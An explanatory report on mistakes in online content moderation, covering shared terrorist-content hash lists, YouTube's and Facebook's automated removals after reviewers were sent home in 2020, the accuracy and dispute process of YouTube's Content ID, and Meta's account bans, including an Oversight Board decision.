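Companies also share hashes, so a mistaken entry can affect several platforms. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit, runs a shared list of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. At the end of 2024 the list contained about 2.3 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents, according to GIFCT (2025). Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, Discord, LinkedIn and Pinterest were among the services using the list or preparing to use it. TikTok, Snap and Roblox were among seven new members in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), though members do not have to use the list.

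Suppose a reviewer at one company mistakes a news report about an attack for propaganda. The company turns the video into a hash, labels it as glorification of terrorism and adds it to GIFCT's list, which stores the hash and label but not the video. A second company then finds a matching file uploaded by one of its users. If its software removes every match, the company repeats the mistake without anyone there watching the video. A reviewer who watched it before removal could catch the mistake.

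GIFCT leaves that choice to each company, and adding a hash doesn't trigger automatic action on other platforms. The risk depends on how far companies trust one another's entries. It is probably greater where the content's meaning depends on context, as it often does in the category for glorifying terrorist acts, which covers about three quarters of the hashes labeled by type of content.

Companies can tell one another when they disagree with an entry. According to GIFCT (2022), all members can see this feedback, and the organisation's procedures had already dealt with mistakes in the list. But by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, and most of it agreed with the entry. The other 98% aren't necessarily correct, because other companies may never have checked them.

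Correcting an error is also harder when several companies have acted on it. A successful appeal on one platform does not restore the video anywhere else. Even if the company that added the hash withdraws it, the others still have to delete any copy from their own lists and find and restore the posts they removed. Companies keep removed content for limited periods, so the original video may no longer be available for checking. A user who tries to post the video on a rival platform may find it blocked there too.

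The Colombian cartoon probably did not spread this way. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, thought the bank involved was likely Meta's own. CDT (2022) added that it was unclear whether Meta kept the GIFCT hashes in the same bank or managed them separately.

Lists of child sexual abuse material leave less opportunity for a second review. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and helps remove such material, shares hashes so that companies can block known images without viewing them, as IWF's *All-time hash data* explains. This spares reviewers and limits how often strangers see images of the victims, but it means that mistakes must mainly be prevented before an image joins the list. Some hotlines therefore require three trained analysts to confirm each image. If each analyst independently made a mistake 2% of the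 time, all three would wrongly approve only eight images in a million. Shared training or guidance could make all three err together more often.

Outsiders cannot search GIFCT's list for mistakes, because only member companies that have signed an agreement have access. When the list was much smaller, Just Security reported that dozens of civil society organisations were concerned about its lack of transparency. GIFCT has since commissioned a human-rights assessment and published more about the list's contents. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with taking steps to prevent misuse, while participants in the discussion it describes called for continuous checks. The 2021 human-rights assessment also recommended developing measures of how companies use the list, which GIFCT was still considering at the end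 of 2022. Without such measures, even GIFCT would struggle to establish how many posts companies had removed because of a wrong entry.

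## What happened when reviewers were sent home in 2020?

In mid-March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Facebook, Google and Twitter sent home most of the people who reviewed posts for them. More than 30,000 people had been doing this work for the largest social networks (Scott and Kayali, 2020, *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content*). The companies worried about how to protect users' data in reviewers' homes, so at first they let software make many of the decisions. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* called this a "forced experiment". It is still the nearest thing to a public test of removing human review.

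YouTube's software normally flagged suspicious videos, and reviewers decided what to do with them. Every quarter the reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). On 16 March YouTube announced that its automated systems would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that some of these videos might not break its rules.

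The software had been set up to pick videos for human reviewers. Google had deliberately configured it to find content that *may* break the rules, according to the company's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*. Such a system can raise many false alarms because reviewers discard them. If it removes videos itself, every false alarm becomes a wrongful removal.

### YouTube's choice

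The 1,000 invented posts used earlier, 50 of which break the rules, illustrate YouTube's problem. With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier flags 72 posts, 48 of which break the rules. If reviewers check all 72 without mistakes, they remove those 48 and clear the other 24.

Now suppose half the reviewers go home. If the platform still requires human review, the remaining reviewers can check only 36 of the 72 flagged posts. They remove about 24 violations, and about 26 stay up. If the platform instead removes all 72 posts without review, only two violations stay up, but it also removes 24 posts that broke no rules.

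YouTube described much the same choice. It could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations online, or it could "cast a wider net", which would also remove some innocent videos. It chose the wider net and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

YouTube also tried to limit the harm from its mistakes. It issued no strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Twitter similarly ruled out permanent suspensions based on software alone.

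### YouTube's results

The table compares the first quarter of 2020, which included about two weeks of the new arrangements, with the second quarter. The totals come from YouTube's enforcement report, as cited in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | January–March | April–June | Second quarter ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
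| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 1.9 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 2.0 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 3.9 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.05 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1 |

The enforcement report lists 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, which makes the increase 87%. Some press reports, including TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, give 5.6 million for that quarter, which would fit YouTube's own statement that removals more than doubled.

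Appeals doubled mainly because removals nearly doubled. Users were hardly more likely to appeal a given removal than before, so the number of appeals is weak evidence that YouTube was making more mistakes. The doubling in the share of appeals that YouTube granted is better evidence.

A rough calculation suggests that the additional removals were especially unreliable. If 6.1 million of the second quarter's removals led to as many appeals and reinstatements as in the first quarter, the other 5.3 million led to about 159,000 appeals and 120,000 reinstatements, meaning about 75% of appeals succeeded. The true rate could be lower, because software probably also made more of the decisions among the 6.1 million.

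The 1.4% in the last row is closer to a minimum for YouTube's error rate than to the rate itself, because 97% of removals never led to an appeal.

The increase in removals looks smaller when compared with earlier quarters. The first quarter's total was about two million below normal, according to WARC (2020). YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so the increase over a year was only 27%. The reversal rate had been steadier, at 22% in the last quarter of 2019 according to figures Tubefilter (2020) published at the time, although YouTube later revised its data for that quarter.

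### Who lost videos and accounts

Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reported that child safety became the most common reason for removal, with 3.8 million videos. YouTube said that this category also included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might endanger children.

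People documenting wars were at particular risk, because their footage can resemble extremist propaganda. The Syrian Archive preserves evidence of atrocities and tracks whether such videos stay online. It found that the share of Syrian human-rights footage taken down from YouTube rose from 13% to 20% in early 2020, according to *Youtube's artificial "intelligence" takedown algorithm mass-deletes evidence of war crimes*. That is an increase of about half, though Jeff Deutch, a researcher there, described it as roughly a doubling. The figures don't show how many of the videos broke YouTube's rules, but they do show a change in this material that isn't visible in YouTube's overall totals.

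The number of channels YouTube closed stayed at about two million. This is consistent with withheld strikes having protected accounts, but it isn't strong evidence. BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* reported that more than 90% of the closures were for spam, scams or misleading content, so closures for other reasons could have risen sharply without changing the total much. Scott and Kayali report that scores of Syrian activists lost their accounts overnight in 2020, often with no right to appeal, but they don't identify the platforms.

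### Facebook removed less of some things

Facebook also relied more on software, but in some categories it acted against far fewer posts. The table gives the company's figures for Facebook and Instagram as first published. Most of the numbers for the first two quarters come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), and those for the third quarter come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

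| Posts acted against | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
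| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, blamed the falls for suicide and child-exploitation content on the shortage of reviewers. He told journalists that such graphic material was very hard to review at home with other people around (Facebook, *Press Call Transcript*, 2020). Losing one reviewer could also affect many posts, because matching software has fewer decisions to copy when reviewers judge fewer images.

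Instagram's figures fit this explanation well. Enforcement against suicide and child-exploitation content fell sharply when reviewers left and recovered after many of them returned. The recovery strengthens the evidence, because a long-term decline would not normally reverse at that point.

But some of the recorded fall in enforcement against suicide content came from how Meta classified posts. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* discloses that the company had acted against some of this content under its rule on violent and graphic content and later reclassified it as suicide and self-injury. It doesn't give the number of posts. The fall in enforcement was therefore smaller than the original figures show, although Meta may have only marked some of these posts as disturbing instead of removing them.

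Facebook's enforcement against suicide content began to fall too early for the loss of reviewers to explain the whole drop. The company acted against 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. The first-quarter total was 66% lower than the previous quarter's, but stopping enforcement completely for the last two weeks of March would have lowered it by only about 15%.

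Enforcement against child exploitation rose slightly on Facebook but halved on Instagram, although the same company ran both. Hate speech removals more than doubled on Facebook. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes this increase to the company's expansion of automated enforcement in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. That expansion would probably have increased removals even without the pandemic.

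### Facebook's missing appeals

Facebook could not always offer appeals during this period. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, but the company did not promise to look at the post again. According to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), appeals over adult nudity fell from 2.3 million in the first quarter to 12,600 in the second, and appeals over hate speech fell from 1.3 million to 30,000. EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that Instagram had no appeals.

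Hate speech removals doubled while appeals against them fell by 98%. The appeal figures measure access to appeals, not users' satisfaction with the decisions. At the time, Meta did not count users' expressions of disagreement as appeals, and it began counting those that led to another review only in the second quarter of 2022. Scott and Kayali mistakenly describe the 12,600 appeals as successful.

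Facebook's staff still found mistakes by looking for patterns in users' disagreement, and restored posts where they found a problem. In the second quarter, as Gizmodo reported, the company restored 533,000 posts removed under its terrorism rules and 135,000 removed under its rules on organised hate, all without an appeal. These equalled about 6% and 3% of the posts it acted against in each category that quarter, although some of the restored posts may have been removed before it began.

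Both percentages are higher than YouTube's 1.4%, but that may be because Facebook searched harder for its mistakes in these categories, not because it made more of them. Counting only successful appeals would have missed nearly all of these 668,000 restorations.

### The reviewers return

By August 2020, most of Facebook's reviewers were working again, now from home, and a small number had returned to offices to handle graphic material. In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers after its greater reliance on software had led to a record number of removals (Tubefilter, 2020).

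Mohan's reason was that people make "more nuanced" decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, according to the version of the article reposted by Low (2020). Mohan also defended the original policy, saying that because machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", YouTube had chosen to err on the side of protecting users, even if that meant removing a "slightly higher number" of videos (quoted by Digital Trends). The increase was 87%, which is hard to call slight even from an unusually low starting point.

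There is no single date on which automated decisions ended and human review resumed. In April 2021, YouTube said it would "continue to rely more on technology" to find and remove videos because infections were rising in some parts of the world.

### How good an experiment was it?

When YouTube sent reviewers home in 2020, it also let its software remove content with less certainty, deliberately accepting more mistakes. Its higher reversal rate reflects both changes, so the rate doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Had YouTube required greater certainty before removing anything automatically, it might have made fewer wrongful removals and missed more violations.

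What people posted also changed. Brookings reported that user traffic reached record levels, and more uploads would lead to more removals even if the software's error rate stayed the same. YouTube added rules on Covid-19 misinformation in May. Scott and Kayali report that campaigners in France found over 40% more hate speech on Twitter. A classifier's precision would tend to improve if violations became more common, but it could get worse if people posted unfamiliar kinds of innocent content. Total removals can't show which effect was larger.

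The appeals system changed too. YouTube's extra staff may have judged cases differently or cleared a backlog from the previous quarter, and in June 2020 YouTube revised how it counted appeals and reinstatements. These changes could affect the reversal rate, but they could explain the whole increase from 25% to 50% only if YouTube's appeal reviewers had become far more lenient within months. YouTube's own explanation is simpler. It expected its software to be less accurate than people in some cases and prepared for more appeals.

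The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. In early 2025, YouTube's *Transparency Report* showed a quarter in which users appealed 5.1% of 9.5 million removals and won 15% of the appeals, well below the 25% of early 2020. But YouTube reinstated about 0.8% of all removals, slightly more than the 0.7% of early 2020, because users appealed a larger share of removals. The reversal rate alone would suggest that YouTube had become much more accurate, even though the share of removals reinstated would suggest a slight decline.

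Nobody outside the companies knows how much human review they lost. Rosen said that Facebook had no exact numbers when asked whether it had fallen by half or a third. YouTube reported that software first detected 95% of the videos it removed, but that figure doesn't measure how many were removed without human review. Without that count, the error rate of fully automated removals can't be calculated, even with perfect data on appeals.

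Missed violations are even harder to measure. Facebook stopped estimating how often users saw violent content or adult nudity in the second quarter, and its first estimate for hate speech covered the third. Its 22.5 million hate speech removals could therefore reflect more hate speech, better detection or more mistakes. YouTube later began publishing the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, which it estimates from samples that reviewers check. According to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, this share was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2020. It measures the violations that the system missed, but not the videos that it removed by mistake.

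Even so, the evidence strongly supports the narrower conclusion that YouTube removed more innocent videos when it let software tuned to find suspicious videos remove them as well, and accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas. YouTube predicted these extra removals, chose to accept them and later reported them. Instagram's figures suggest that losing reviewers can also weaken enforcement where software depends on their decisions. Neither result gives an error rate for automated moderation in general, let alone for the language models that platforms have adopted since.

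YouTube could have learned much more with little extra work. It could have estimated how many automated removals were wrong, without relying on appeals, by having its remaining reviewers check a random sample of 400 each week. To measure the effect of human review, it could have assigned some flagged videos at random to a reviewer and left the rest to software, then had experts check the decisions in both groups.

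Researchers can sometimes approximate such an experiment by comparing posts that score just above and just below a threshold, since the posts are similar but the software acts on only one group. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* applied a version of this method to 412 million Facebook comments. It found that in threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even among other participants. This is better evidence of cause and effect than anything from 2020, but it doesn't show whether the deletions were correct.

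## What do copyright matching systems get wrong?

In 2020, YouTube let its software remove videos without human review as an emergency measure, but it has long handled copyright this way by design. Its matching system, Content ID, looks for music, films and television programmes in users' videos, and usually acts before a person has watched the video. Outsiders can test the system by uploading music whose copyright status they know. These tests give better evidence of its mistakes than users' complaints do.

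### From reference file to claim

A record company needs YouTube's approval to use Content ID. Once approved, it supplies a reference file, such as a recording of a song, and an instruction for what to do with any video that contains it. YouTube makes a fingerprint of the file and compares uploads with it. If part of a video matches, the system places a claim on the video and carries out the instruction.

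The company can block the video, monetise it or track its viewing statistics, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*. Monetising means running advertisements on the video and sending the company the revenue, sometimes with a share for the uploader. The instruction can differ by country, so a video might earn money for a label in France while being blocked in Japan.

Most claims divert money and leave the video up. Rights holders monetised over 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The share of claimed videos that people can still watch is slightly lower, because YouTube blocks any Short (a vertical video) of one to three minutes while it has an active claim, even if the claimant asked only for the advertising money.

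A mistaken claim of this kind deprives the uploader of any income the video was earning, while a mistaken block keeps viewers from watching it. Neither normally leads to a strike. YouTube issues one only if the claimant also sends a copyright removal request, a formal legal demand that YouTube take the video down.

### Disputing a claim

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can contest it in up to three steps. The table combines the rules in YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* with those in its copyright transparency report.

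| Step | Who decides | Time limit | How the claimant can keep the claim alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | Reinstate the claim, or request removal of the video |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | Request removal of the video |
| Counter notification | YouTube checks the paperwork; a court decides if the claimant sues | 10 business days | Show evidence of legal action |

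If the claimant does nothing within the time limit, the uploader wins. An uploader whose video is blocked can skip the dispute and start with an appeal, which shortens the wait from 30 days to seven.

On YouTube, the claimant judges both the dispute and the appeal. YouTube says it doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine whether a use qualifies for an exception to copyright. It is right that a platform can't see private contracts, but this process lets a company with a financial interest in the outcome decide twice before anyone neutral can.

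The dispute process is meant to compensate by demanding more of the claimant at each step, until the claimant must go to court or give up. Each step is also riskier for the uploader. A valid removal request brings a strike, and several strikes can close the channel. A claimant can send a removal request at any point, even in reply to the first dispute. Some requests give seven days' warning, during which the uploader can avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video.

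YouTube has published a full breakdown of what happened to claims from the second half of 2023.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes the uploader won | 2,775,188 |
| Disputes the uploader lost | 1,405,147 |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute | 179,008 |
| Appeals the uploader won | 97,175 |
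| Failed appeals that ended in removal | 13,486 |
| Counter notifications after those removals | 2,996 |

Uploaders did not appeal about 94% of the disputes they lost. Of the 81,833 appeals that failed, 84% ended when the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Some of these uploaders probably realised they had no case, while others may have had a good case but feared a strike. The figures don't show how many were in each group.

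Even a counter notification may not force the claimant to sue, because YouTube first checks that it is complete and clearly explains the uploader's rights. YouTube forwarded only 21% of the counter notifications it received about copyright removals of all kinds in that half-year.

### Why the dispute rate says little about accuracy

Content ID makes nearly all its claims automatically. According to YouTube, the share was 99.63% in the second half of 2023. In 2025 it made about 2.5 billion claims. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them, or about 12.8 million, and won 67.42% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. Successful disputes were therefore about 0.35% of all claims.

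A low dispute rate doesn't show that the system is accurate. Accuracy would explain it, since many claims concern ordinary copies of well-known songs, but the rate could also be low because most wrong claims go undisputed. For example, YouTube's published figures are consistent with 5% of the claims in 2025 being wrong. That would be about 125 million mistakes, and the 8.7 million successful disputes would account for only 7% of them.

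Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. Those who earn nothing from a video lose no money when someone claims its advertising revenue, and others may earn too little to justify the effort. Uploaders can also cut out or replace the music, which ends the claim without recording a dispute. EFF adds that dissatisfied uploaders can't put pressure on YouTube by leaving, because they have nowhere comparable to go.

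The penalty also affects the dispute rate. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that people requested through YouTube's public web form in 2025, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. The form is open to anyone, so it probably attracts more bad requests. But requests made through it also take videos down and lead to strikes, which gives uploaders much more reason to object.

In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 0.54% of automatic copyright claims and 1.13% of those that rights holders made by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Rights holders use manual claims for videos that the software has missed, including those that use a work very briefly. These cases are harder to judge, so the lower dispute rate for automatic claims doesn't show that software would be more accurate than people on the same videos.

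The share of disputes that uploaders win, 67%, is just as hard to interpret. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), the company counts a dispute as resolved in the uploader's favour if the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30 days run out, and its figures don't separate the two. A label with millions of claims has little reason to study a dispute over a video with forty views, so some uploaders win although the claim was valid. Others lose although the claim was invalid, because the claimant made the decision. The 67% therefore isn't the share of disputed claims that were wrong, and it can't be applied to the 99.5% of claims that nobody disputed.

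### Testing Content ID from outside

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert avoided these problems in *Out of Tune?* by uploading several thousand private videos and recording how Content ID responded. They report an over-enforcement rate of 45% (claims on videos that should have had none) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (no claim where there should have been one).

The two percentages come from different sets of music, so they don't mean that Content ID is wrong nearly half the time. Tushnet (2025), in *IPSC*, supplies the missing detail in notes on a talk Bechtold gave about the study in August 2025.

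| | Free classical music | Commercial music |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 790 compositions that are out of copyright, in recordings with licences that allow reuse | 4,000 tracks from Spotify, covering different levels of popularity and types of publisher |
| Correct response | No claim | A claim |
| Wrong responses | 45% claimed | 45.4% not claimed |

Content ID had a false positive rate of 45% on the classical music and a recall of 54.6% on the commercial tracks. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, depends on how often people upload each kind. If 990 of 1,000 music videos contained commercial tracks and 10 contained free classical recordings, Content ID would make about 541 correct claims and four or five wrong ones, a precision of 99%. If the videos were split evenly, it would make 273 correct claims and 225 wrong ones, and precision would drop to 55%. YouTube as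 a whole is probably much closer to the first mixture, but someone who uploads only free classical recordings could still expect wrong claims on about 45% of them.

Bechtold and colleagues blame the errors mainly on YouTube's rules about who may use Content ID, and describe the matching technology as advanced. The results for commercial music support this view. Four claimants made more than half of all claims, and enforcement was 37.5% higher for major labels than for smaller ones. Only copyright owners with complex needs can get direct access to Content ID. Smaller labels must send removal requests or use a distributor, which usually keeps 20–30% of the revenue. Content ID can't find a song unless someone has supplied a reference file for it.

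But a missing claim is a mistake only if the owner wanted to make one. Tushnet suggested that Spotify might own some of the music attributed to "small labels" and have no interest in policing it on YouTube. If so, the true rate of under-enforcement is below 45%.

One cause of the over-enforcement, according to the study, is "copyright trolls", who collect advertising money by claiming to own compositions that belong to nobody. One of them made three times as many claims as Universal, the next most frequent claimant. An audience member thought "fraudsters" was the better word, since a troll owns the rights it enforces.

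Matching is probably at fault too. Bechtold said that Content ID can't tell apart different performances of the same Bach piece. A label that owns a recording of a Bach partita has no rights over anyone else's performance of it. The same problem occurs on other platforms. In 2018, the Daily Herald reports, Sony claimed the pianist James Rhodes's own performance of Bach, which he had recorded in a living room and posted to Facebook. The public notes don't show how much of the 45% came from false owners and how much from confused performances, so the study's emphasis on access rules is better established for missed claims than for wrongful ones.

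Copyright lasts for different periods in different countries. Some compositions are free to use in the United States, where protection ends after 95 years, but are still protected in Europe. A Content ID claim can be limited to the countries where it is valid, but in 60% of the cases tested, the claim applied worldwide. As a result, Americans could not freely use music that was no longer protected in their country.

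### Claims by the wrong owner

A reference file can contain material that the company supplying it doesn't own. In a case YouTube describes, a news channel uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) reports that after Jimmy Fallon's talk show featured the video game Beat Saber, the system treated footage of the game as if it came from the show, although the game's makers wanted players to post it.

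Music made from shared material causes the same problem. Two musicians may both have a licence to use the same instrumental track. If one of them submits a finished song as a reference file, Content ID can claim the other's song. In all these cases, the software matches the sound correctly, but the record of who owns it is wrong.

Like the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's image bank, one bad file causes the same error repeatedly, here on what may be thousands of videos. YouTube has a more complete remedy than Meta had in that case. Its staff and software look for suspicious files and ask the company that supplied them to review them. If the company doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it, including those nobody disputed.

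Some false claims are deliberate. In the best-documented fraud, two men used a business called MediaMuv to claim the rights to more than 50,000 songs they didn't own. They reached Content ID through AdRev, a company that already had access. American prosecutors said the men collected more than $20 million in royalties from 2017 onwards. Both pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a federal court sentenced one of them to almost six years in prison.

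Uploaders would have had trouble spotting this because their videos did contain the songs, so the claims looked like any others. The main victims were musicians who didn't know that someone else was collecting their money. Musicians without access to Content ID had no reference file of their own that might have exposed the conflict.

Musicians who notice a false claim can end up asking the false owner for permission. Techdirt's *YouTube's $100 Million Upload Filter Failures Demonstrate What A Disaster Article 13* (2018) describes how a third party claimed a song by The Fat Rat, a popular musician, who disputed the claim and lost. YouTube said the decision was up to "the content owner", meaning the third party.

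YouTube limits access to Content ID partly to prevent such abuse. In 2025 only 7,626 rights holders could use it, and 4,454 did. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests sent through the public web form to be likely false ownership claims, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. That comparison includes only the abuse YouTube detected, and the MediaMuv fraud lasted for years inside the restricted system.

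### Fair use and parody

A claim can be wrong even if the match is correct and the claimant owns the work. In the United States, fair use allows people to copy parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and parody. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Many other countries have narrower exceptions for quotation or parody.

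A fingerprint match can show that twenty seconds of a song appear in a video, but not whether the speaker is analysing the song or using it as background music. A parody with new words over the original backing track may match just as a pirated copy does. Better matching won't solve this problem, and may lead to more claims against reviewers and teachers because a more sensitive system finds shorter excerpts.

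Monetising these videos is less severe than blocking them, but Grosse Ruse-Khan argues in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (2020) that users still lose out. If the law lets a critic use a clip for free, the clip's owner has no obvious right to the income from the criticism. YouTube and the claimant both profit from the arrangement, so they have little reason to change it.

YouTube considers copyright exceptions when it handles requests from the web form. It sometimes asks claimants to confirm that they have thought about fair use, and it refused 0.42% of requests because of such exceptions in the second half of 2023. Automatic claims take effect without this step. Fair use comes up only if the uploader disputes the claim, and the claimant then decides the dispute.

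Legal expertise can be of little help in disputing a Content ID claim, as New York University's law school found. In 2019 its Engelberg Center posted a panel discussion in which two musicologists, who had testified on opposite sides of the copyright case over the song "Blurred Lines", explained how they compare songs, playing short clips to illustrate their points. The video then received Content ID claims, and one of the music companies blocked it. The centre disputed the claims, arguing that its use of the clips was fair use, but the rights holder rejected the dispute for several songs (Weinberg, 2020).

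Four claims remained. The centre's staff couldn't find out whether losing would mean one strike or four, and three strikes could close the law school's entire channel. They contacted YouTube privately and learned some weeks later that the claims were gone, but YouTube never answered their question about strikes. YouTube now states that one video can carry only one copyright strike at a time, which would have removed their worst fear. An ordinary uploader in 2020 wouldn't have had that assurance or contacts at YouTube.

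Fear of penalties can also change what people make, and works they decide not to post don't appear in the dispute figures. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed 14 artists in the European Union after its copyright directive had given platforms more reason to filter uploads. Most said they censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting it. The sample is small, consists of volunteers and covers many platforms besides YouTube, so it can't show how common this is.

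### The case for automation

Rights holders have a strong argument for automation based on volume. Content ID made about 6.9 million claims a day in 2025. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 21,000 full-time workers, and they would be checking only videos that software had already matched, which would be impossible to find by hand.

Speed also matters, because a new film earns much of its money soon after release. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads, many of them films from major studios, with more than 250 million views in total. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube in 2025 before the film was removed or the count ended. YouTube answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many films the system missed.

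Some uploaders evade matching by mirroring the picture, putting a border around it or changing the pitch of the sound. YouTube has to make its matching loose enough to catch these copies without flagging works that are merely similar. Requiring a person to approve every match would reduce mistakes, but it would also give pirated copies more time to attract viewers.

Automation also benefits many uploaders. If a label couldn't monetise a wedding video that used its song, it would have to ignore the video or demand its removal, which could give the uploader a copyright strike. With Content ID, the video usually stays up and the label gets paid. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion this way.

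Independent musicians often complain that too little automation is available to them. Maria Schneider, a composer who owns the rights to her music, compares Content ID to "an exclusive country club" because YouTube won't let her use it to block unauthorised copies. Opening it to everyone would help musicians like Schneider and would probably reduce the under-enforcement that Bechtold and colleagues found. It would also let many more people submit false reference files, each of which could affect thousands of videos. YouTube could reduce that risk by checking ownership more carefully before it accepts a file, which it would need to do only once per work rather than once per video.

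## How do people lose accounts by mistake, and what do they lose?

An uploader usually loses one video, or the income from it, to a wrong copyright claim, but someone who is wrongly banned can lose everything they have posted, along with their contacts and any business that depends on the account. Meta's process for deciding on bans has the clearest public description of any platform's, because in June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision about a permanently closed account.

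### Two routes to a ban

Meta can close an account after a series of violations or a single serious one, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

Under the strikes system, Meta removes the post, tells the user which rule it broke and may add a strike to the account. For most rules, Meta adds no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. Strikes expire after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta disables the account once it reaches a set number of strikes, with a separate limit for severe strikes.

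The Board calls the other route "one and done". Meta can disable an account for one violation if it is serious enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or making a credible threat to kill someone. Meta told the Board that it assesses these cases individually and considers the user's behaviour and recent activity. The Board also warns about errors in automated decisions on this route, which implies that software, rather than a person, makes some of them.

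The invented figures below show why mistakes on this route are so dangerous. As before, suppose 10 million people each post 1,000 times a year without breaking a rule. The platform closes an account after five ordinary strikes in a year, or after one grave violation.

| Type of mistake | Chance per post | Innocent accounts closed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strike, with mistakes spread evenly | 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 |
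| Ordinary strike, with all mistakes falling on 1% of users | 1 in 100 for those users | About 97,000 |
| Grave violation | 1 in 1 million | About 10,000 |

In the first row, each person averages 0.1 wrongful strikes a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting five in a year is about 0.1⁵/5! × e^(−0.1), or roughly 8 in 100 million. Wrongful findings of a grave violation are a hundred times rarer than wrongful strikes, but they close about 10,000 accounts because one is enough to close an account. The strikes system gives little protection to the people in the second row, whose posts the software regularly misreads. Successful appeals would lower all three numbers. The last number would rise if a platform closed accounts at a classifier score low enough to be suitable for hiding a suspected abuse image.

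### The ban that the Oversight Board upheld

The Board's case involved an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta permanently disabled his account in 2025, and the Board agreed that the threats justified this.

People decided to ban the account. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and they passed the account to internal experts. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that insulted her, but it identified the threats only after her second. The user was close to the strike limit but had not reached it, so Meta used the one-and-done route. Meta had initially missed the violation, and the correct ban that followed depended on the victim's contacts.

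The Board was much less satisfied with Meta's rules. Users have to consult several pages to understand the two routes, and some of the information conflicts. One page lists five strikes as the threshold for a possible 30-day block on creating content, while another lists ten. The Board also found it hard to distinguish "egregious" violations, which can end an account at once, from "severe" ones, which earn strikes.

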